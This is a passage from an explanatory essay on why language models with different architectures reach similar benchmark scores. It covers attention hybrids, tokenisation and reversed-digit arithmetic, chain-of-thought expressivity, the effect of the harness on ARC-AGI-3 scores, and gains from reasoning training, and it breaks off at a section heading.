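Developers have three main ways to avoid the computation required by full attention, in which every token can draw on all earlier ones. Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens. Sparse attention uses a quick scoring step to select only the most relevant parts of the earlier text. Hybrid models combine attention layers with linear recurrent layers.

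Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list 59 releases from 14 model families up to 22 September 2026 and could classify 58 of them. They call any mixture a hybrid, even one that only combines sliding-window and full attention. The table separates such mixtures from hybrids with recurrent layers.

| Period | Releases | One type of attention | Several types of attention | Attention and recurrent layers |
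|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 2026 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Under the broad definition, hybrids rose from 36 to 63 percent of releases between the last two periods. The share with recurrent layers rose only from 24 to 33 percent, and six of the nine such releases in 2026 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. All 58 releases use attention. Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba and chose the releases by hand, so the shares are not estimates for the whole industry. They date MiniMax's M2 to May 2026, when its technical report appeared, although LMSYS (2025) discussed the design in November 2025. Moving M2 to the earlier period barely changes the shares.

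Several developers have changed course.

| Developer | Earlier design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (May 2025): full attention | Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026): three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025): full attention with compressed keys and values | Kimi K3 (July 2026): three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, for each attention layer |
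| Nvidia | Nemotron-H (April 2025): Mamba with some full attention | Nemotron 3 (December 2025): the same kind of mixture |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024): full attention with compressed keys and values | V3.2 (December 2025): sparse attention. V4 (June 2026): attention to compressed summaries of the text, sparse in some layers |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 and M1 (January and June 2025): seven recurrent layers for each full-attention layer | M2 (October 2025): full attention. M3 (June 2026): mostly sparse attention |

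Tan and colleagues also examined eleven of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Five are hybrids with recurrent layers, and the other six use various combinations of full, sparse, compressed and sliding-window attention. One of the eleven, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the many-routes reading now has support at a far larger scale than in the matched experiments. But the eleven models cover only a small region of possible designs, since all of them can still look up individual earlier tokens.

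### The reasons developers give

Most of the stated reasons concern the resources needed to process long texts. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer needs 512 MiB of memory and a recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB. But a developer can save most of that memory without recurrence. A common variant of attention, in which several queries share keys and values, needs 128 MiB, and a sliding-window layer needs only 16 MiB.

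*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the team's hybrid, which uses attention in every fourth layer, as a compromise between cost and exact recall. The team compared it with two other designs by training one model of each on 480 billion tokens. Each model had 25 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. Averaged over nine benchmarks, full attention scored 49.9, a model with sliding windows in three quarters of its layers scored 51.2, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 53.8. The hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one set of programming tasks. The team trained only one model of each design and had already adopted hybrids, but the result agrees with the advantage that Merrill and colleagues measured in smaller models.

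The theory that hybrids can solve problems transformers can't seems to have had little influence on their adoption. Gated DeltaNet needs the negative-eigenvalue extension to swap values in its memory. Merrill and colleagues point out that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot hybrid, all leave it out. The update rule the Qwen Team gives for its newest model also lacks the extension.

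Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* presents the recurrent layers as a way to improve how information flows along the text. K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as the previous model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, but changes to the architecture, training methods and data all contributed to that gain. DeepSeek put its aim for V4 in the title of its report, "Towards highly efficient million-token context intelligence".

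### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese company, adopted a hybrid early and then gave it up. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that in the company's preliminary experiments, a hybrid with recurrent layers called Lightning Attention beat sliding-window models of comparable speed on every measure, especially at finding a detail hidden in a long text. MiniMax released two large hybrids in 2025, but that October it released M2 with full attention in every layer.

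Sun, who led M2's initial training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, but a larger one was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But without training an even larger model, the team could not tell whether the improvement would hold or what other weaknesses the tests had missed.

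Rounding errors had also caused serious trouble during reinforcement learning with M1, and the recurrent memory was more sensitive to low-precision numbers than attention was. The available software handled two common time-saving methods poorly: reusing stored work when conversations share the same opening, and drafting several tokens with little computation before the full model checks them. Sun thought these problems could be solved, but not yet well enough for a commercial product.

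MiniMax also tested a version of M2 that used sliding-window attention in some layers to reduce compute. The team converted a model trained with full attention and continued training it for up to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the scores.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
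| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language with the help of a grammar book | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The two designs are indistinguishable on MMLU and mathematics and differ only on long texts. This is strong evidence that even very large models can tie because the tests are insensitive to their differences.

The conversion may have made sliding windows look worse than they are. Sun found that the parts of the model that look up earlier text form early in training and hardly change afterwards, so a model trained with windows from the start might do better. One that the Qwen Team trained this way beat full attention on average. But its training texts were at most 32,000 tokens long, and at those lengths MiniMax's tuned models also showed only small and mixed differences.

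Some people took MiniMax's decision as proof that alternatives requiring less compute than full attention had failed. In *minimax m2*, tscholak argued that the company's reasons strengthened the case for efficient hybrids, though tscholak's own team was building such hybrids.

MiniMax itself kept looking for a design that needs less computation. Its next model, M3, has 3 layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sparse method, which divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores every block, and applies attention only to the 16 most relevant, always including the most recent. Each query in a sparse layer therefore draws on at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

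Lai and colleagues compared this method with full attention in models with 109 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The losses were almost indistinguishable. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU and 77.5 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, while the full model scored 67.0 and 75.0. With a million tokens of text, sparse attention needed 28.4 times less computation, and it processed the input 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. The scoring step still compares each token with all earlier ones, so by their formula the saving in computation would level off at about 32-fold on longer texts.

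### The hardware lottery and entrenchment

Lai and colleagues kept to attention partly to "maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure". In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of advantage the hardware lottery. An idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. In one of her examples, deep neural networks, researchers had most of the necessary methods decades before graphics processors made such networks practical.

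Graphics processors work best when they do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. A recurrent layer must read and rewrite its entire state to generate each token, but does little arithmetic on that state. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) studied a pure Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's state takes up 48 MiB per text, or 24 GiB when a chip handles 512 texts at once. Shrinking the state to an eighth of its size made generation 2.55 times as fast, but accuracy on a retrieval test fell from 71 to 57 percent. A chip that moved data faster relative to its speed at arithmetic would reduce the need to shrink the state.

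Better software can also make an architecture faster. The Qwen Team wrote its own GPU code for Gated DeltaNet, which runs two to three times as fast as an existing open-source version when computing outputs and about twice as fast when computing weight changes. A team without programmers who could write such code could reasonably have rejected the same architecture as too slow. Any comparison of training speed therefore partly reflects how much work people have put into each design's software.

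Training recipes also entrench existing architectures. The Qwen Team had to refit its formula for choosing learning rates and batch sizes when it adopted a new architecture and optimiser. Another problem showed up only after models were tuned as assistants. Hybrids whose attention layers had no position encoding did about as well as the others in initial training, but after tuning they were much more likely to keep writing without stopping. By contrast, Lai and colleagues converted a full-attention model to sparse attention during the last 400 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens, and most of its scores stayed close to those of a model that kept full attention.

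Still, transformers are easier to replace than porby's argument suggests. Researchers published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024, and Alibaba released a model built on it nine months later. If transformers stopped improving, developers could probably switch within a year or two to a design that runs well on existing chips, though switching to one that needed new chips would take much longer.

### The designs that nobody scales up

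Developers try new designs in small models first and drop the ones that run slowly or fall behind. The rejected designs usually stay private. Outsiders asked about MiniMax's sliding-window experiment because the company had accidentally left code for it in M2's public release.

Small tests can also reject good designs. MiniMax's early tests passed a hybrid whose weakness appeared only at scale. A similar test could fail a design that performs worse at small scale but has a better scaling exponent, and developers would not discover the mistake because they would never train the design at a larger scale.

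Developers also copy successful designs. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the eleven leading models, combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Because of this copying, the eleven models provide fewer than eleven independent tests of which designs work.

### Why close scores reveal little

Models with different architectures appear together near the top of public rankings. Tan and colleagues chose their eleven leading models from one such ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Of these, MiMo-V2.6-Pro mixes sliding windows with full attention, GLM-5.3 uses sparse attention, and Kimi K3 is a hybrid with recurrent layers.

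Even equal scores would not show that these three architectures are equally good, because K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, while MiMo uses 42 billion and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion. If K3 tied with the other two, its recurrent layers might be less efficient, or its data or tuning might be worse. The recurrent layers might also be more efficient and make up for a weakness elsewhere.

We can learn even less about architecture from rankings of closed models, because their developers don't publish the designs, so outsiders can't tell whether two rivals tied with different architectures or with nearly the same one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A short lag or frequent changes in the lead would show that companies can catch up with one another, but not that they do so with different technical approaches, since rivals train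 on much of the same public text, read the same research and often use the same chips.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the comparisons they run before choosing a design, including the failures, as MiniMax did with its sliding windows. Testing the hardware explanation would require training a design that graphics processors run badly, such as a network in which every step depends on the previous one, at the scale of the leading models and on chips built for that design. If it clearly beat transformers trained on the same data, the similarity of current designs would be partly due to the chips they share. If it only matched them, that would suggest that the data, the training task or the many-routes reading explains the similarity. None of the 58 designs that Tan and colleagues classified provides this test, because all of them rely on attention or recurrent layers that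 train in parallel.

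## Changing inputs and outputs while the model stays the same

Porby argued that developers can often get large gains with little effort by changing a model's inputs, outputs or task. This is easier to test than a claim about untried architectures, because researchers can keep the same network, and sometimes the same trained weights, and change only the form of the problem or the answer.

### Writing the digits in reverse

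Arithmetic shows how such a change can work. To add 128 and 367 on paper, you start on the right. 8 + 7 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is 9, and 1 + 3 is 4. A language model that writes the answer in the usual order, 495, has to produce the 4 first. That digit depends on every column, because a carry can travel from the rightmost column to the leftmost. For example, 128 + 371 is 499, but 128 + 372 is 500.

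If the model writes the answer backwards, as 594, each digit depends on much less information. The 5 depends only on the 8 and the 7. The 9 depends on the 2, the 6 and the carry. The carry isn't written in the answer, but the model can work it out from the previous column, where an 8, a 7 and a written 5 must mean a total of 15. The same rule works for every column, however long the numbers are.

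*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. When the digits of each answer were in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85 percent, even with 10,000 training examples. When the digits were reversed, the same network went from failing to adding almost perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. In one comparison, accuracy was 87.18 percent with the usual order and 99.97 percent with the reversed order. The reversed examples also had a marker at each end, which may account for part of the gap.

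Lee and colleagues also checked whether the network had learned the simpler rule by replacing the first two digits of its answer with random wrong ones and asking for the third. The network trained on reversed answers was always within 1 of the correct digit, as expected if it added the column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong. The network trained on the usual order was within 1 only 62 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also found that three-digit addition takes fewer examples to learn when the answer is reversed.

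But reversal doesn't always help. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same size to add four numbers instead of two, and it learned faster with the usual order. In both formats it learned the thousands digit of the sum first. Zhao and colleagues think training begins with the easiest statistical pattern, which here is that large hundreds digits in the inputs tend to give a large thousands digit in the sum. When they put random thousands digits in the training answers, the network also failed to learn the other digits, even in the reversed format, where those digits come first and don't depend on the thousands digit. Training therefore doesn't always find the simplest rule for a task. Zhao and colleagues also used a million training examples, far more than Lee and colleagues, which may have reduced the benefit of an easier format.

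Reversal also helps less when a single column is hard to work out. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that reversal helped a small transformer multiply by a one-digit number but brought no obvious improvement when both numbers had several digits. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on sums, the reversed format did worse than the usual one, probably because GPT-3's earlier training data contained so much arithmetic written normally.

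### How a model splits numbers

Changing how numbers are written can help a model do arithmetic without retraining. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3529456 gives 11831536, which becomes 118, 315 and 36. The groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, lines the groups up.

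*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems, with and without commas in the numbers. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well, so the models' familiarity with commas in numbers doesn't explain the gain. Adding spaces, which gave the models more tokens to process, didn't produce the same gain.

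The errors also suggested that the grouping was the cause. When the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either number in the question, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 percent of the time. In almost all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong.

These models date from March 2023, and the gain was already smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested newer models and found that some were at least as accurate on numbers with commas as on plain numbers, but that other number formats generally lowered accuracy.

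The tokeniser affects both what a model reads and what it must write in one step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separated the two effects by training small transformers to add three-digit numbers, with all numbers written in reverse. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved copies of each model.

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct answers |
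|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | One token per digit | 100% |
| One token per digit | One token for the whole number | 98.9% |
| One token for the whole number | One token per digit | 98.6% |
| One token for the whole number | One token for the whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer matters most. Their training curves support this, because models that wrote one digit at a time learned reliably, while those that wrote the whole number at once often didn't. The best copies support it less clearly, since splitting either the question or the answer into digits was enough to reach nearly 99 percent.

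The form of the answer also changed what the networks computed internally. Baeumel and colleagues could read all three digits of the answer from the activations at the equals sign in models that wrote the whole number at once, but only the first digit in models that wrote one digit at a time.

Differences in how models split numbers can distort comparisons between architectures. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10 percent reported how the models split numbers, while 69 percent compared models that split them differently without saying so. Two released models could therefore get similar or different arithmetic scores because of their tokenisers. The problem is probably smaller for other kinds of question, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the tokeniser usually had a minor effect on tests of general knowledge.

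### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer that answers immediately can perform only as many dependent steps as its layers allow. If it writes intermediate steps first, each token returns as input to the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before answering can carry out a computation about 3,200 layers deep. Each written token carries little information between passes, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but later passes can also look up what earlier ones stored at the same depth or below.

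The puzzle of balls and cups becomes easy when the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so the model can produce it in a single pass.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps by comparing it with a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. With t written steps, a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can reproduce everything the transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The table gives the consequences.

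| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Everything that needs only a fixed number of states, including swaps of five objects |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Even a finite number of steps can be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length is enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. For a network that takes 10,000 tokens to describe, that is on the order of 100 million steps.

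The proofs also assume a somewhat idealised transformer, with simplified attention and slightly more general normalisation than usual, and they don't show that training will find suitable weights. Still, they show that the limits parallel architectures share restrict a transformer less when it can write down its progress, so the advantage Gated DeltaNet gains from negative eigenvalues matters less. But writing more doesn't help a recurrent network that has already lost an entry from a long list, unless it rereads the list.

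Early experiments with small models showed that written steps also make learning easier. When Lee and colleagues included the digit sum and carry for each column in their training examples, their transformer learned three-digit addition perfectly from 2,000 examples, fewer than half as many as it needed with reversed answers alone. With every step spelled out, 1,000 examples were enough, though each example was much longer.

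The choice of steps made a large difference. In Lee and colleagues' subtraction tests, a model that first decided which number was larger did considerably worse than one that subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. Most of the errors came from the comparison. In another test, they filled the written steps for addition with random digits. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it had learned to ignore the steps, which means that a model's written steps don't prove it used them.

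A model can also use written steps to improve the format of its own input. Singh and Strouse prompted GPT-3.5 with examples whose answers began by repeating the problem with commas added. The model did the same and performed nearly as well as when the question already had commas.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Keeping or losing intermediate work had an especially large effect in a recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it may output and what it can remember.

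With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can still use earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores, in percent, for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

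| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the harness alone made a difference of 36 points. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

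In the Standard harness, accuracy rose with effort, but the gains shrank from 16 points between medium and high to 5 and then 3 at the next two steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. The results don't give a precise relationship between accuracy and the length of reasoning, because effort is a setting, not a token count, and Astra scored lower with low effort than with none. With the adapter, effort hardly affected accuracy. If the "none" setting produces little hidden reasoning, the adapter had little to keep, and most of the gain at that setting must have come from better handling of the game's history.

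ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. Astra's Standard score is 62.7 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which is not a Standard score.

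The adapter's score instead measures how well the model does when it works as its developer intended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

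The better harness didn't make up for the difference between the models. Astra in the Standard harness scored well above Sol in the better one, although Sol's 38.3 percent comes from the public games, where it had scored higher than on the other games.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In the Astra test, only the software around the model changed. In its analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), ARC Prize compared changing the architecture with changing how the model reused its own output. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published HRM in June 2025. The model has only 27 million parameters and, in a design inspired by the brain, combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. Sapient reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize test. In that test, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

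ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

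An outer loop mattered much more. HRM feeds each prediction back into the network to refine it, up to a set number of times. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop, which changed what the network learned. A model that trained with up to 16 passes but used only one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a model that trained with one.

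The training data also explained much of HRM's score. The model learns from the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, but not from the answers it must predict. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from training, it still scored 31 percent, down from 41 percent.

HRM identifies each puzzle by a learned label and never receives the puzzle's worked examples alongside the new grid, so it can't be used on a puzzle that was absent from training. ARC Prize reports that, according to HRM's developers, providing the examples had worked well on larger datasets, but labels worked much better on the small ARC collection. Their response doesn't address the finding that an ordinary transformer does almost as well.

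Later work supports that finding. A post from MIT's Poggio Lab reports that Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) replaced the two modules with a single stack of eight layers, applied repeatedly, and got similar results on Sudoku. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, kept the refinement loop but used one network of about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. Training even a small network this way can take a lot of computation. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training took more than 48 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, well above the competition's limit.

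These results fit the many-routes reading, because three different networks did well inside the same kind of loop. But the puzzles are a narrow test, and the models trained on examples from the same puzzles they had to solve.

### Whether the ability was already there

One objection to porby's claim is that a new format only reveals what a model has already learned. This is true of the commas and the harnesses, which left the weights unchanged. GPT-3.5 could already add long numbers if the digits lined up. The objection doesn't apply to reversed answers or HRM's loop, because those networks trained in the new format and learned something different.

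Written steps fall between these cases. The model must already be able to carry out each step, so in that sense it has the ability. But if the usual conjecture about circuits is right, no transformer, whatever its weights, can track five objects through arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. The ability to follow a long series therefore depends on both the model and the steps it has written.

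The distinction matters for explaining why models get similar scores, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what a system can do today. In the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Those scores were low partly because the harness kept discarding the models' work, but a reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the whole approach had reached a limit.

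It also matters for forecasts, because repairing a faulty format can bring a large gain, but only once. The size of that gain depends on how much of the model's ability the old format hid. A better harness could add almost nothing to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The success of a repair may also depend on earlier training. OpenAI easily turned on two existing settings, but they suited Sol because OpenAI had trained it to work with access to its past reasoning.

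Porby's claim therefore holds best where a format hides or scrambles something the model needs. The change is then often simple, but someone has to find the fault first. A new format may help little if the old one hid nothing important, as with the small transformer that multiplied long numbers. Published examples probably overstate the typical gain, since researchers have less reason to report a format that made no difference.

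## Changing the training data and the training task

A new training task or new data changes what the network learns. It can therefore give the model an ability that its earlier training never rewarded, which no change of architecture could do.

Early neural networks for language mostly learned from labelled examples, such as film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. A network can sort these reviews perfectly without knowing any chemistry. A better architecture might need fewer labelled reviews, but it would be no more likely to learn chemistry. Next-token prediction removed this limit because the next token in any text serves as the label. A network can therefore train on a chemistry textbook, and knowing some chemistry helps it predict the text.

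Next-token prediction is limited because it rewards imitation, and published solutions usually leave out the false starts and checks that led to them. In addition, a one-token final answer makes up only 0.2 percent of the loss in a 500-token worked solution. A model can therefore predict such solutions fairly well and still get most of the answers wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

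The next change of task was to reward models for correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the method, which usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem. Yue and colleagues used eight solutions per problem when they compared training methods.
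2. A program checks each solution, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and any other a reward of 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the reward it expected. It makes the tokens of better solutions more likely and those of worse solutions less likely.
4. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle starts again. Many versions limit how far one update can move the model.

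In GRPO, a common version, the expected reward is the average reward across the model's solutions to the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution's reward is 0.75 above it and each wrong one's is 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The model must therefore succeed occasionally before training can help. If it solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct solution. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, training on that problem alone is practically useless. This is why the new task builds on next-token prediction rather than replacing it.

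Nothing in these steps requires attention. Any architecture that can write text and assign probabilities to its tokens can be the starting point.

### The same model before and after

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained model as its ordinary assistant V3. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 data from Epoch AI, V3 scored 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. Their 90 percent intervals don't overlap. The best models without reasoning training were improving by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point gap between V3 and R1 equals roughly a year of that progress.

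Other developers' models show similar gaps.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 133.1 | R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024): 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | 7.5 |
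| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024): 129.4 | o1: 142.7 | 13.3 |

None of these pairs isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, and that R1's training also included worked examples. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't confirmed that their reasoning models started from the ordinary models in the table. The reasoning models also write much more before answering, so part of each gap comes from extra computation during the test.

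Epoch AI also expressed the gain in units of computation. It fitted a curve relating pre-training computation to benchmark scores within one family of models, then used the curve to estimate how much more computation the ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across the benchmarks and models studied, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold.

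Epoch AI used the Claude models to estimate roughly how much of this gain came from the training and how much from longer reasoning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI attributes about half to each. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each.

Epoch AI thinks the total gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues, however, extrapolated a 77-fold gain from the transformer for the largest budgets of 2017, and a larger gain for later ones. They measured loss on ordinary text, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

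Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models needed less than 20 percent more training computation than their ordinary counterparts, and its estimates for DeepSeek imply about 18 percent. The computation needed to answer questions rose much more, since extended reasoning increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10- to 20-fold. Later developers also used more computation for training. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assumes that reinforcement learning took between 10 and 100 percent as much computation as pre-training. Part of the later progress therefore came from using more computation on the new task.

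### Whether reasoning training caused the acceleration

Epoch AI also reports that its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. This estimate comes from fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that held the record between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes. Two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, but Epoch AI didn't compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

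The timing seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the bend. The 90 percent interval for its date ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September.

But the method can make a jump look like an earlier bend. The two lines must meet, so the second has to start before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. In Epoch AI's newer data, which have separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points higher in September 2024, when reasoning models first became available. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, seven months earlier. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

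Some of the acceleration came earlier, though. The best score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). By October 2024, an ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had reached 134.3. These scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that ordinary models had also begun to improve faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. The report cautions that more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. Epoch AI's later analysis counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its trend of 14 points a year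 includes any gains from better data, larger budgets and new architectures.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions, but only about a year of earlier data was available, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

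This pattern is better evidence of cause than the dates are. If the gains came only from larger models or more text, there would be little reason for them to be larger in subjects with checkable answers. In Epoch AI's comparison of ordinary and reasoning models, about 10 percent of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained little, for instance, at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. But they also did better on a test of open-ended, creative answers, so the pattern isn't perfect.

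### New ability or greater reliability

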